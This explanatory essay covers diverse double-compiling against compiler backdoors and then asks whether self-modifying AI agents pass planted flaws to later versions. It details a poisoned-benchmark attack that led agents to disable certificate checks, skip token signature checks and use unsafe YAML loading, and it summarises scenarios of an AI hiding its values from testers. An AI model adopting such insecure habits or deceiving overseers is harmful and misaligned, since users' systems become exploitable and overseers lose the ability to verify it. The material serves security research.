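If every builder uses the same subverted compiler, all their hashes match and the backdoor stays hidden. Diverse double-compiling uses a compiler with a different origin to rebuild the suspect compiler from source, then compares the result with the suspect binary. Henry Spencer described the idea in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler's (2009) doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, turned it into a complete procedure with a proof and several demonstrations.

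### Two compilations and a comparison

The test needs two binaries and two pieces of source code:

- **A** is the compiler under test, the binary that someone wants to check.
- **Source A** is the code that A supposedly came from.
- **Source P** is the code of A's parent, the compiler that supposedly turned source A into A. The parent is often just an older version of the same compiler.
- **D** is the second compiler. Wheeler calls it the trusted compiler, meaning that the tester has good reasons to think it contains nothing hidden that would affect this test.

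As before, B(S) is the binary that compiler B produces from source S. The tester then does three things:

1. Compile the parent's source with the second compiler: D(source P) = stage 1.
2. Compile the claimed source of A with the result: stage 1(source A) = stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

The tester never has to run A or its parent. Source P and source A are often the same, because developers commonly compile a new version of a compiler with itself before releasing it, so that it benefits from its own latest optimisations. In that case, the tester compiles the same source twice.

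Wheeler recommends that the tester first rebuild A the way its developers say they built it. If the result differs from A, the tester is missing some detail of the original build, and the full test would fail for the same reason. Wheeler compares this check to the control in an experiment. It can't replace the full test, because a subverted compiler can pass it, as Thompson's did when Cox rebuilt it from clean source.

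### Why different compilers agree at the second stage

Two compilers almost never produce the same machine code from a program as large as a compiler. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, doesn't need them to, because the tester compares the binaries one compilation later. Wheeler complains in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that readers keep assuming otherwise.

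Wheeler's example is a C program that prints the result of 2+2. Two working compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries will print 4. The same applies to a compiler, which is a program whose output is another program. Stage 1 and A's real parent are two translations of source P. They contain different instructions but follow the same rules, so they should produce the same bytes when each compiles source A. D can even be a compiler for a different type of processor, which Wheeler considers an advantage.

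This works only where the programming language defines what the program should do. Wheeler also describes a program that reads a whole number and adds one. It prints 6 on any system when given 5, but its output for 2,147,483,648 may vary between systems because the C standard guarantees only much smaller whole numbers. The parent's source must therefore avoid such cases, at least where they would affect the compilation of source A.

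### A toy compiler, clean and subverted

Suppose a processor can double a number with either ADD, which adds the number to itself, or MUL, which multiplies it by two. A toy compiler's source contains the rule "translate *double* as ADD" and also uses *double* in its own code. The second compiler, D, translates *double* as MUL. The toy compiler is its own parent, so the tester uses the same clean source in both steps.

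| Binary | Instruction inside it | Instruction it writes for *double* | Hidden code |
|---|---|---|---|
| D(clean) = stage 1 | MUL | ADD | none |
| stage 1(clean) = stage 2 | ADD | ADD | none |
| A, if clean | ADD | ADD | none |
| A, if subverted | ADD | ADD | X |

Stage 1 contains MUL because D compiled it, but it writes ADD because that is the rule in the source. When stage 1 compiles the same source, the resulting binary, stage 2, contains ADD. Stage 2 has nothing left from D and is identical to a clean A.

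In the subverted version, A contains hidden code, X. When A compiles the login program, X adds a backdoor. When A compiles the clean compiler source, X copies itself into the result. A(clean) is therefore identical to A, and the preliminary check finds nothing wrong. But D has no X to copy, so X is missing from stages 1 and 2. The final comparison shows that A contains code that the source doesn't account for. Comparing A with stage 1 would have been useless, because they differ even when A is clean.

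### What Wheeler proved

The main theorem has one line:

If stage 2 = A, then A corresponds exactly to source A.

"Corresponds exactly" means that the binary does what the source specifies and nothing more, less or different. Apart from definitions, the proof uses two assumptions:

1. D translates source P accurately.
2. Source P, when accurately compiled, gives a compiler that translates source A accurately.

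The first assumption implies that stage 1 is a faithful version of the compiler that source P describes. Together with the second, it implies that stage 1 translates source A accurately, so stage 2 corresponds exactly to source A. If A is identical to stage 2, then A also corresponds exactly to source A. The tester also has to trust the computer that runs the test, the program that compares the files and the way the files were copied.

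The second assumption is that source P, the parent's source, has no bugs that affect how it compiles source A. Source A can contain any number of bugs, or even a backdoor, and the theorem still holds, because A will contain them too.

Wheeler also proved that clean compilers pass the comparison under normal conditions; the theorem would be of little use if they usually failed. This second proof keeps the assumption about D and adds three more: A's developers built it from source A with the parent, the parent binary corresponds to source P, and the compiler described by source P is portable and deterministic when it compiles source A. A deterministic compiler always gives the same output for the same input. It may use random numbers if the tester can fix the starting value. D doesn't have to be deterministic, because variations in its output don't carry over to stage 2. A short third proof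 shows that the parent binary corresponds to source P if the compiler that built the parent translated source P accurately.

If stage 2 and A differ, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the proof doesn't show which. The cause could be an attack, or just a date or folder name in the binary. A harmless compiler would also fail the test if someone had added a few unused bytes to the end of A.

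Wheeler used one program to find the proofs and another to check every step, so there is little reason to doubt the logic. The practical question is whether the assumptions hold for a particular compiler, especially D. D can be slow and buggy. It can even contain backdoors, as long as they don't affect this compilation. If D does corrupt stage 1, the most likely result is a false alarm, because stage 2 will then usually differ from A. A subverted A passes only if D causes exactly the same hidden code to appear in stage 2.

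### The demonstrations

Wheeler published the first demonstration in 2005, using the Tiny C Compiler (tcc) as the compiler under test and GCC, the widely used GNU compiler, as the second compiler. He compared the main program and its supporting library, using an intermediate file format for the library because the final format includes the compilation time.

The first comparison failed, and Wheeler traced the failure to two bugs in tcc. One was a mistake in converting numbers, which made a tcc compiled by tcc write some instructions in six bytes where a tcc compiled by GCC used three. The other was that tcc stored a ten-byte number in twelve bytes without setting the last two, so they held whatever was already in memory. After he worked around both, the files were identical. Neither bug was related to an attack, so the test can also find ordinary compiler errors. But tracking them down took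 a lot of work, and anyone who gets a mismatch may have to do the same.

The second demonstration is the only one of the three with a planted attack. Wolfgang Goerigk had written two small compilers for a version of Lisp, one correct and one with a self-copying backdoor. Both could reproduce themselves from the correct source, and both compiled a factorial program identically. They differed on a stand-in for a login program, which the bad compiler changed to print "INCORRECT" instead of "CORRECT". Wheeler used an existing Lisp system as D. Stage 2 matched the correct compiler but not the bad one, which had about 270 extra lines. Those lines included a check for the login program, which no correct compiler would need.

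The third was GCC, to show that the method works on a large industrial compiler. Wheeler and a colleague first tried to check the copy of GCC that came with the Linux distribution Fedora, but had to give up because Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how it built the compiler. Wheeler then built his own copy of GCC 3.0.4 and tested it, with Intel's C compiler as D. He chose such an old version partly because Intel's compiler couldn't easily compile several newer ones.

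This comparison also failed at first. GCC's build process was supposed to recompile everything at each stage, but it reused one library from the previous stage, so the finished compiler mixed the output of two compilers. GCC also stored the name of the build folder in its binary, so Wheeler had to use the same folder name for both builds. After he corrected the build process, all seven files matched, including the main compiler of about 6.2 million bytes.

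The GCC result shows that the method is practical at that scale, but it doesn't show that any copy of GCC people had installed was free of tampering. Wheeler also tested only the C compiler and its closest helper programs. He left out the assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, though he says a tester could include them with more effort.

### Later uses

Skrimstad applied the method to his own attack on the Go compiler. According to Wheeler's page, he used three starting compilers, one more than the basic method needs, and detected the backdoor. In a 2023 master's thesis, which Wheeler also lists, Niklas Rosencrantz tried the method on a made-up theft of bitcoin.

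Wheeler believes the first public use of his method on someone else's binary was for Mes, the small compiler GNU Guix uses in its bootstrap. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019) describes how developers from GNU Guix, Nix and Debian each compiled Mes with a different major version of GCC, then used the result to compile Mes again. All three got the same final binary, and later work produced it with tcc too. In *GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!* (2020), Wheeler agreed that this was his method but said the compilers weren't as diverse as one might like. Three versions of GCC share much of their code and history, so a backdoor in an early version could have reached all of them. The tcc result is stronger evidence, although Wheeler found few details about it.

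Newer projects try to make the test routine or find more diverse starting points. *Diverse Double-Compiling in a CI/CD environment*, a master's project by Christensen, automates the test for tcc as part of the ordinary build process. It treats every starting compiler as potentially malicious and relies on agreement between them. *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (Huberdeau, 2026) presents pnut, a C compiler that can start from any standard Unix shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A tester can repeat the process with different shells, such as bash, dash, ksh and zsh, and compare the results. Pnut can already build tcc, and in February 2026 Huberdeau was packaging the steps so that others could reproduce them. The eventual goal is to build GCC this way, according to *Pnut*, a page by the project's funder, NLnet.

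### Could the second compiler be subverted too?

One objection is that the tester must now trust D instead of A. If D adds the same X to the toy compiler, stage 1 and stage 2 both contain X, and the subverted A passes.

Wheeler accepts this but points out that the attacker now has to subvert two compilers in matching ways. The tester also picks D, possibly long after the attack, and can repeat the test with several compilers. An attacker who doesn't know the choice would have to subvert every likely candidate. The tester could even write a simple compiler and keep it secret, since D only has to compile one program and its speed doesn't matter.

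He suggests several ways to make a shared backdoor less likely. D could come from a different organisation and have no code in common with A. It could be much older than A, because an attacker would have had trouble preparing it for a compiler that didn't exist yet, though the tester would then need a copy that nobody could have altered since. The tester could also run D on different hardware and a different operating system, or rewrite the source in an equivalent form so that hidden code fails to recognise it.

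An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson provides some evidence against relying on diversity. Programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler replies that those were honest mistakes, while a self-copying backdoor takes clever, deliberate work that two teams are very unlikely to duplicate by accident. His reply seems right about accidents, but it doesn't cover an attacker who subverts both compilers or a component they both depend on. The strength of a match as evidence therefore still depends on how separate the two compilers are.

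D may be too slow or too limited to replace A for daily work. Replacing A would also leave everyone dependent on D alone, with nothing to check it against.

D can also be a compiler built up from a tiny seed, as in GNU Guix's bootstrap. A commenter on the Linux news site LWN, mjg59 (2022), proposed this approach in *Compiling Rust with GCC*, starting with an assembler written directly in machine code. Another commenter, paulj (2024), argued in *Very cool* that bootstrapping efforts like this support Thompson's point, because most people have neither the skill nor the time to do the work. Most people do lack them, but a few competent groups could do it and publish the hashes for everyone else.

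In a 2023 mailing-list discussion, Andrius Štikonas went further and argued that such a bootstrap makes diverse double-compiling unnecessary, because a compiler built from a tiny, readable seed is already trustworthy. Someone pointed out in reply that these bootstraps still have other dependencies, such as the kernel and Guile in GNU Guix's case. Wheeler sees the methods as complementary, since bootstrapping reduces the number of binaries that people have to trust and diverse double-compiling can check those that remain.

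### A match doesn't clear the source

Wheeler says that passing the test doesn't show that a compiler is harmless. It shows that the compiler's binary matches its source, so people can find out what the compiler does by reading the source. He gives an example from 2016, when people discovered that Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 Update 2 was quietly adding calls to a data-collection function to the programs it compiled. The test typically wouldn't have caught this, because it looks for differences between a binary and its source, and a compiler's source can itself contain unwelcome behavior.

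Reviewers have to read the parent's source as well. Suppose an attacker adds a self-copying backdoor to the source of version 2 of a compiler and deletes it from the source of version 3. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack. If version 2 is the parent of version 3, D will compile the backdoor from version 2's source into stage 1, and stage 1 will copy it into stage 2. Stage 2 will then match the subverted version 3, even though version 3's source is clean. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because source P (version 2) no longer describes a compiler that translates source A (version 3) accurately, but only someone who reads version 2's source would know that. Wheeler advises repeating the test on every release before anyone compiles with that release.

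Source code is easier to read than machine code, but an attacker can write source that misleads the reader. In 2003, someone tried to add a backdoor to the Linux kernel in two lines that looked like a harmless check. The lines used a single equals sign, which changes a value in C, where a reader would expect the double sign that compares values. The developers caught it because their tools flagged an unexplained change. An attacker can also exploit bugs in a compiler that nobody has subverted. Wheeler's page cites a 2015 demonstration by Scott Bauer, Pascal Cuoq and John Regehr, in which innocent-looking code added to sudo, a program that grants administrator rights, became a backdoor only because the compiler mistranslated it.

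This limit matters more for AI agents than for most programmers, because agents mostly write source code. Wheeler notes that when a computer runs a script directly from its source, there is no separate binary where a compiler could hide anything. The interpreter is usually a compiled program, so diverse double-compiling can help check it. But the technique can't find a fault that the agent wrote into the script itself, such as a disabled certificate check.

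## What plays the compiler's part in an agent that writes its own tools?

Reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling both rely on a compiler following fixed rules when it turns source code into a binary. An agent similarly turns a task description into a program. How much of Thompson's argument applies to agents depends on how closely the agent's work resembles compiling.

The closest match is an experiment in which a coding agent rebuilt itself. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, had a language model write a 926-word specification for a simple agent that takes a task, calls tools and reads the results. He gave it to Claude Code and asked for an implementation in a single Python file. The resulting program worked without manual edits. He then gave that program the same specification and the same request, and it wrote a second working agent. In his notation, F takes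 a specification, s, and an existing agent, and returns a new agent:

agent0 = F(s, Claude Code)

agent1 = F(s, agent0)

A compiler that builds its own next version follows the same pattern, but it should eventually reproduce itself byte for byte. Monperrus required only that both agents meet the specification, and he checked this by hand. Both agents are scaffolds that send text to an external model, so the experiment rebuilt the scaffold without changing the model's weights.

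### Matching the parts

In the earlier notation, B(S), the output depends only on the compiler B and the source S. Wu and colleagues describe an agent as a model, a search function that retrieves skills, standing instructions and a skill library. All of these affect what the agent writes for a given task, so together they play the part of B.

| Compiler | Agent with a skill library | Agent that edits its own scaffold |
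|---|---|---|
| Source code | Task description | Description of the change to make |
| Compiler binary | Model, scaffold and retrieved skills | Model and current scaffold |
| Compiled program, such as login | New skill | Code the agent writes for its users |
| Next compiler | Same model and scaffold, larger library | Next version of the scaffold |

Thompson needed two additions to the compiler, one to attack login and another to copy the backdoor into new versions of the compiler. In a skill library, one piece of harmful code can do both, because the agent can run a stored skill and also imitate it when writing new ones.

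### Can skills and scaffolds pass a flaw on?

Malka and colleagues set three conditions for self-propagation: the build process trusts a tool before building it from source, an earlier copy of the tool modifies a newly built one, and the modified copy later does the same to its successor.

Skill libraries easily meet the condition about trust. NixOS eventually rebuilds its seed tools from source, but a saved script has no cleaner original to rebuild from, so the agent uses it as it is. If the library accepts outside contributions, an attacker can supply the first bad skill. Wu and colleagues cite an audit of 98,380 skills in public marketplaces that found 157 malicious ones. In a closed library, the first flaw would have to come from the agent's mistake or from something it read.

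A self-editing scaffold also goes into use without anyone rebuilding it. Roesner and Kohno assume the seed agent is clean, so in their attack the flaw first appears in a later version, which the system accepts because it scored well.

A model that reads a stored skill may repeat its harmful part in a new one, but the skill doesn't modify its successor in the way that strip does, so copying happens only some of the time. Even with nothing around the code to encourage it, one model in Wu and colleagues' tests copied a plain malicious skill in 11.1% of relevant tasks. A self-editing scaffold passes on flaws more reliably. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a parent edits a copy of its own files to make a child, so any flaw the edit doesn't touch stays in the child.

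For the chain to continue in a library, the search has to retrieve the new skill for a later task, and the model has to imitate it again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search retrieves a bad skill for 40 later tasks, the agent stores a new skill in half of them, and a tenth of those new skills repeat the harm. The bad skill then produces 40 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2 more on average, so the number of bad skills grows. If the search retrieves it for only 10 tasks, the average is 0.5 and the spread tends to die out, although existing copies stay until someone deletes them. In a self-editing scaffold, the chain continues only if the system chooses the flawed version as a parent, which is likely if the flaw raises the benchmark score or leaves it unchanged.

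Skill libraries and self-editing scaffolds can therefore both meet all three conditions, but neither is certain to. A flaw in either can persist just because nobody removes it. It doesn't have to come back after the clean source is restored, as Thompson's backdoor did.

A true equivalent of the compiler would be an agent that restores a flaw after someone has deleted it. Information about the flaw would have to survive somewhere else, such as in another skill, a memory file, old logs or the weights. Roesner and Kohno continued evolving contaminated agents under four conditions, but did not delete the flaw by hand first in any of them.

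Monperrus's experiment suggests how a full version might work. Suppose agent0's standing instructions told the model to weaken any login program it writes, and to copy the same instructions into any coding agent it writes. Agent1 would inherit both instructions, even though the specification was clean. Monperrus didn't test this. A major difference from Thompson's compiler is that anyone who opened agent1's Python file could read the instructions.

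### Where agents differ from compilers

Thompson's backdoor was hard to find because it existed only in a binary. Agents mostly save scripts and plain text, so a reviewer can find a harmful line by reading the file. But Monperrus recommends auditing the specification instead of every line of generated code, and suggests treating the code as a build product that can be regenerated. He cites an OpenAI team of three to seven engineers that used Codex to produce a million lines of code in five months, without writing any by hand.

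Few teams could read that much code closely. But a reviewer who checks only the specification is in the same position as someone who read Thompson's clean source. Monperrus calls the specification the only artifact that an engineer can read and audit directly. This claim is hard to accept for a single Python file, but more plausible for a million lines. In small projects, then, people can avoid the compiler problem as long as they keep reading the output.

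**Copies can look different.** A compiler backdoor copies exact instructions, but a model can write different code that does the same thing. Roesner and Kohno's example of a disabled certificate check uses the Python function `_create_unverified_context`. One of their contaminated agents instead created a normal secure context, then switched off its hostname and certificate checks in two more lines. A search for the function's name would miss this. Wu and colleagues also note that the agent chooses a new name for each skill it writes, so a list of banned names doesn't help.

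Rewriting the source can stop Thompson's attack, but it is weaker protection here because a model can recognise a similar task in different words. However, a model copies less exactly than a compiler, so a backdoor that depends on a particular password or web address fails if the model gets one character wrong. Bad habits already common in ordinary code probably survive better. Roesner and Kohno had much more success with the certificate flaw than with a custom backdoor.

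**Plain English can carry the flaw.** Unlike a compiler, a model reads comments. Wu and colleagues made imitation more likely by adding comments such as "copy this verbatim" to their planted skills. In two of the three systems that Roesner and Kohno attacked, the flaw was an English instruction in the scaffold, with no code involved. One instruction told SICA to provide a way to disable certificate checks "when needed", and the model then disabled them in every neutral test task. A reviewer has to test such an instruction as well as read it, because no rules settle how a model will apply an English sentence in the way that a programming language's rules largely settle what a line of code does.

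**An agent's output varies from run to run.** Thompson's subverted compiler added its backdoor every time it recognised the source code it targeted, but an agent may write a safe tool on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next, so a single clean result proves little. If a flaw appears in 10% of an agent's outputs, a tester who checks ten independent outputs has a 35% chance of not seeing it (0.9^10). Bringing that chance below 5% takes 29 outputs. Agents that haven't been tampered with also produce different files from the same request, so a mismatch between two files isn't evidence of tampering.

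The weights are the part of an agent most like a compiler binary, because people can't read them, but they usually stay the same when the agent edits its scaffold. If someone has subverted the weights, every new version of the scaffold is at risk because it uses the same model, even if nothing is copied from the previous version. Switching to a clean model removes the subverted weights, but not what the old model already saved.

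Providers can also update a model without the user doing anything. Monperrus therefore advises teams to fix the model version, generate code in a controlled environment and keep a full record of each run. A team can use those records to check which model it used, but not whether the model's weights were sound.

### Who has compared AI with Thompson's compiler?

Several writers have made the comparison, but many apply it to training models, not to tools or scaffolds. The essay *Is a Self-Iterating AGI Vulnerable to Thompson-style Trojans?* is about a hypothetical AI that designs its own successor. It treats the training data and network design as the source code, and the trained model as the binary. In its example, a tester asks the AI which futures it values, gets an alarming answer and demands a correction. The AI could actually change its successor's values, or it could train the successor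 to hide them and pass the deception on.

The essay concludes that people would have "no real way to find out" which it had done. Thompson's example doesn't support a claim that strong, since someone who examines a compiler's binary can find the backdoor. The AI would also need to predict how changes in training affect its successor, while Thompson's compiler only had to recognise some text. The essay is a thought experiment and gives no evidence that a model can do this.

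Another forum post, *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, uses the analogy to argue for research into what neural networks compute. It warns that an attacker who can edit a model's weights can add a backdoor, even if the model is otherwise well aligned. It says advanced AI systems probably won't be able to hide their own weights from defenders in the foreseeable future.

McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, also places the backdoor in the weights. In one example, a code-writing model produces exploitable code only when it sees a certain copyright header. The model never builds its own successor, so the example resembles Thompson's login backdoor without the part that copies itself. McDanel proposes that independent models check each other's code.

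AI systems play the compiler's part in a 2026 scenario by Davidson. As *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* summarises it, systems that secretly serve one person or group take over AI research and tamper with training so that their successors have the same loyalty.

The security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, made the comparison more widely known in October 2025. *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (2025) describes how backdoors survive fine-tuning and how each phase of training adds to earlier compromises, then says, "This is Ken Thompson’s “trusting trust” attack all over again." It then extends the point to information that an agent keeps while it runs. For example, a summary of a conversation may repeat an instruction hidden in that conversation. Such information is closer to a skill library, but the passage doesn't discuss tools that agents write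 for themselves.

Herb Sutter, who speaks and writes about C++, quoted the remark that month in *Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and “trusting trust”*. His excerpt stops at the mention of Thompson and leaves out the sentences about summaries and stored state, so the comparison appears to concern training alone. Sutter used the quote to explain why he won't commit non-test code unless he or an expert he trusts has reviewed and understood it. Such a review would catch some harmful tools whether or not the analogy holds.

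By 2026, the comparison had moved to the software around the model. In *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, a shorter account of his experiment, Monperrus asks whether people should trust the specification, the weights, the first-generation agent or the environment in which it runs. In September 2026, Roesner and Kohno treated the self-modifying agent as the "compiler". They kept the weights fixed and let the tools and instructions change, which made it possible to test the analogy on working systems. Thompson's attack began by editing the compiler, while their attacker can only supply the benchmark that the agent uses to improve itself.

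### What carries over from the compiler case

No new experiment is needed to see that Thompson's point about review applies to agents. A clean task description doesn't prove that the resulting tool is clean, because the agent also influences the tool. Having the same agent rewrite the tool isn't an independent check, since the same model, instructions and bad examples may shape the second attempt. Deleting the original source of a flaw doesn't delete copies of the flaw that the agent has already saved.

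Thompson's attack doesn't establish how often this happens in agents. A compiler's behaviour follows from its code, but whether a model copies a harmful example depends on the model, the task and the rest of the prompt. Experiments have to measure how often a flaw enters and test whether later versions keep it, whether it still affects unrelated work, and whether it survives a change of model or an attempt to remove it. Wu and colleagues describe the attack on skill libraries as a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, and this may be a better guide for such libraries than Thompson's compiler. The harmful copies are in files that people can read, but it is hard to find them all before the agent makes more.

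## Can a self-modifying agent pass a planted flaw to its later versions?

A self-modifying agent can pass a planted flaw to its later versions, even if the attacker has no access to the agent. Roesner and Kohno gave three self-modifying agents programming exercises that only insecure code could pass. Later versions of SICA and Hyperagents wrote the same insecure code in tasks that didn't need it, as did later versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine after the researchers changed one of its prompts. The flaw usually survived further self-improvement on clean exercises. But the attack failed with some models and with most of the flaws the researchers tried.

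### An attacker who supplies only a benchmark

In Roesner and Kohno's threat model, the attacker controls the whole benchmark that the agent uses to improve itself, including the tests and the scoring, but can't tamper with the clean seed agent or its model. The attacker could publish a new benchmark and wait for developers to use it, or circulate an altered copy of a well-known one.

The attacker wants later versions to write a particular vulnerability in neutral tasks, which neither require it nor hint at it. For this to happen, the agent must first write the vulnerable code while attempting the benchmark, so that it appears in the logs. The improvement step must then propose a change based on those logs, and the agent must implement that change without correcting the flaw. Finally, the new version must use the resulting tool or instruction in later work.

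### Exercises that only insecure code can pass

The most effective benchmark concerned HTTPS, the encrypted protocol for web traffic. When a program connects over HTTPS, the server presents a certificate, and the program checks that a recognised authority has signed it. If the program skips this check, someone who controls part of the network can pose as the server and read or change the traffic. Python makes the check by default, but a programmer can switch it off with a line or two of code.

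Each of the five exercises asked for a function that fetches a web page, such as `read_url`. In the poisoned version, every test server presented a self-signed certificate, which no authority had vouched for. A function that checked certificates refused to connect and failed the test, so the agent could pass only by turning off the check. The clean version used the same exercises with trusted certificates.

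The tests never checked for the insecure line itself. A developer who read them might see nothing odd, since people often use self-signed certificates on internal servers.

The exercises didn't mention self-signed certificates either, so the agent had little evidence that these servers were special. The easiest rule to draw from the failures was to turn off the certificate check for all HTTPS connections. In ordinary tasks, code without the check connects to a properly certified server just as well as code with it. A test of whether the page arrives will pass either way, so selection doesn't favor versions without the rule.

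The attack also requires a model that can write the insecure code but writes the secure version by default. If the model wrote the insecure version by default, it would pass the benchmark at once, and the improvement step would have no failures to fix.

Roesner and Kohno chose the certificate flaw after testing five flaws on the Darwin Gödel Machine with two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. For each flaw and model, they ran the improvement step 40 times on the seed agent's logs. With the certificate flaw, the step proposed a tool that would write insecure code in 11 of the 40 runs with gpt-oss-120b and 10 with Qwen. When the agents implemented 24 such proposals per model, the flaw ended up in 19 of the tools with gpt-oss-120b and 22 with Qwen.

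Three other flaws appeared in at most 2 of 40 proposals: a missing access check, running untrusted text as code, and following redirects to forbidden servers. The improvement step sometimes corrected the second flaw by including a request for a "safe" way to evaluate the text.

Multiplying the two rates gives about a 22% chance that one round of self-improvement adds the certificate flaw. If that chance stayed the same and the rounds were independent, the flaw would be added at least once in 12 rounds about 95% of the time (1 − 0.78^12). An attacker can therefore succeed even if the agent adds the flaw in only a minority of rounds.

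### Results by system and model

In the full experiments, Roesner and Kohno ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 12 generations, SICA for 4 and Hyperagents for 5. From each poisoned run, they took the highest-scoring version that still carried a relevant tool or instruction. In every run where the attack worked, this was also the version a user would have received. They gave each version 10 new tasks that involved fetching data from public sites with valid certificates, and ran each task three times. The table shows how many of each version's 30 solutions switched off the certificate check.

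| System | Model | Poisoned runs | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | none |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | none |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

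The Darwin Gödel Machine was the hardest to attack. In early trials, the published system never produced a tool that could carry the flaw. Its designers wrote the improvement prompt to encourage general coding abilities and discourage fixes for particular tasks, partly to prevent overfitting to the benchmark. Roesner and Kohno removed this advice and encouraged tools that write ready-made code into solutions. The attacker in their threat model couldn't have made these changes, so the experiment doesn't show that the published system is vulnerable.

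With Qwen, the modified system wrote a tool called `https_fetch_scaffold`, which always returned code with the check switched off. The new agent called it for all 30 solutions. With gpt-oss-120b, one run also produced a tool that was unsafe by default, but the agent never called it. It wrote its own code with the check on, so it kept failing some of the poisoned exercises.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading Anthropic model in late 2025, avoided the flaw in this system. In one run, it wrote a tool that searched for trusted certificates. In the other, it wrote a tool that could disable the check, but only on request.

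Roesner and Kohno left the prompts in SICA and Hyperagents unchanged, and Sonnet wrote insecure code in every test solution in both systems. These prompts call for open-ended improvement, with no warning against changes that suit only one benchmark. Roesner and Kohno think this made the attack easier, though they didn't test it separately. The prompts can't fully explain Sonnet's results, because the researchers had also removed the warning from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Another possible reason is that the Darwin Gödel Machine added tools, which have a definite default, while SICA and Hyperagents added instructions in English.

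The SICA runs show how a model can apply an instruction too broadly. In the Qwen runs, one evolved version checked for signs that a task involved HTTPS, then added an instruction to turn off certificate verification to handle self-signed certificates. The test tasks used ordinary public sites, but Qwen still turned verification off, with the explanation that self-signed certificates required it. The instruction appeared in the first generation of one run and the second generation of the other.

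Stronger models don't reliably prevent the attack, and it works only if the model is fairly capable. Neither Qwen nor the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro could produce useful changes in Hyperagents, so Roesner and Kohno ran Hyperagents only with Sonnet. In early runs, Sonnet also found the reference solutions in the exercises' version history, which exposed it to more of the insecure code. Both Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine had left that history accessible by mistake. The researchers blocked access to it before the main experiments and reported the problem to the Hyperagents developers.

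### Unfamiliar tasks and other flaws

The first test tasks resembled the benchmark, since both were mainly about fetching a URL. Roesner and Kohno therefore wrote five more tasks in which making a connection was only a small part of the work, such as installing a package or finding a city's coordinates. The seven contaminated agents switched the check off in 101 of 105 solutions when the descriptions said "over HTTPS" and in 92 of 105 when the only clue was a web address beginning with https, while the seed agents never switched it off.

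Security-related names didn't reliably help either. A contaminated Hyperagents version still disabled the check in a function called `secure_fetch`.

To test whether the attack worked with other flaws, the researchers gave Claude Code a list of the properties that had made the certificate benchmark effective. Claude Code suggested new flaws and helped write the benchmarks. One of the flaws involved JSON Web Tokens, pieces of signed data that a website can use to record who is logged in. A server that doesn't check the signature will accept a forged token. The poisoned exercises supplied the wrong keys, so the agent could read the data only by skipping the signature check.

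Each system ran once with this benchmark, then attempted 16 neutral tasks three times each. The modified Darwin Gödel Machine omitted the signature check from 43 of its 48 solutions, SICA from 15 and Hyperagents from 35. Before evolution, none of the agents skipped it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's new tool skipped the check when a task used words like "read", but kept it when the task used words like "verify". Every contaminated agent wrote safe code when the function had a name such as `authenticate_user`, so a tester who used only obvious security tasks could have missed the problem.

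A third benchmark targeted YAML, a common format for configuration files. Python's YAML library has an unsafe loading function that can let a malicious file run code. The modified Darwin Gödel Machine used this function in all 30 test solutions. SICA used a less dangerous but still risky loader in 9 solutions, and Hyperagents used it in 23.

The attack worked much less well with a custom backdoor, which made a function return every stored record when a request contained a certain keyword. When the exercises only included the backdoor in their reference solutions, it didn't spread to any neutral task. When the tests required it, the backdoor appeared in 12 of 30 solutions from one of two Qwen runs in the modified Darwin Gödel Machine. SICA and Hyperagents identified the missing keyword as the reason they were failing, but didn't turn it into a general instruction.

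### What survived further evolution

An owner who discovers that a benchmark was bad might replace it and let the agent continue improving. Roesner and Kohno tested this by taking one contaminated agent from each system and evolving it for roughly as many generations again. They compared four benchmarks:

- the original poisoned exercises;
- the clean version of the same exercises;
- CWEval, a general benchmark for secure programming, with a certificate task added;
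- a decontamination benchmark that resembled the poisoned one but penalised disabled checks.

The numbers are again insecure solutions out of 30.

| Benchmark used afterwards | Darwin Gödel Machine, modified (Qwen) | SICA (Qwen) | Hyperagents (Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| CWEval with certificate task | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Decontamination | 8 | 0 | 0 |

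The clean exercises left the flaw in place because insecure code passed them too. The flaw also survived in CWEval, even though the added task there tested certificate checking. That task was to write a generic `fetch_data(url)` function, with no mention of HTTPS. Without that cue, the agent often wrote safe code and passed, so it had little reason to change the bad instruction. When HTTPS appeared in a later task, the instruction took effect again.

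Even with the decontamination benchmark, only Hyperagents removed the flaw completely, by deleting the instruction. SICA produced 30 safe solutions, but its files still contained a narrower version of the instruction, which allowed checks to be disabled when a task explicitly involved self-signed certificates. The Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool alongside the unsafe one but still used the unsafe one in 8 solutions.

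This benchmark required the defender to know what the poison did and which words triggered it. A defender who knew both could also search the scaffold and delete the instruction by hand.

A separate experiment suggests that persistence depends heavily on which model rewrites the scaffold. In *What Survives Self-Evolution*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether a company could recognise a stolen scaffold after a thief had put it through a self-improvement program. They marked the scaffold of an agent that plays a household text game by choosing the order of nearly equal entries in a table of where objects are usually found. The table improved the agent's score, but the order of those entries had no measurable effect, much as disabling a certificate check has no effect on an ordinary test.

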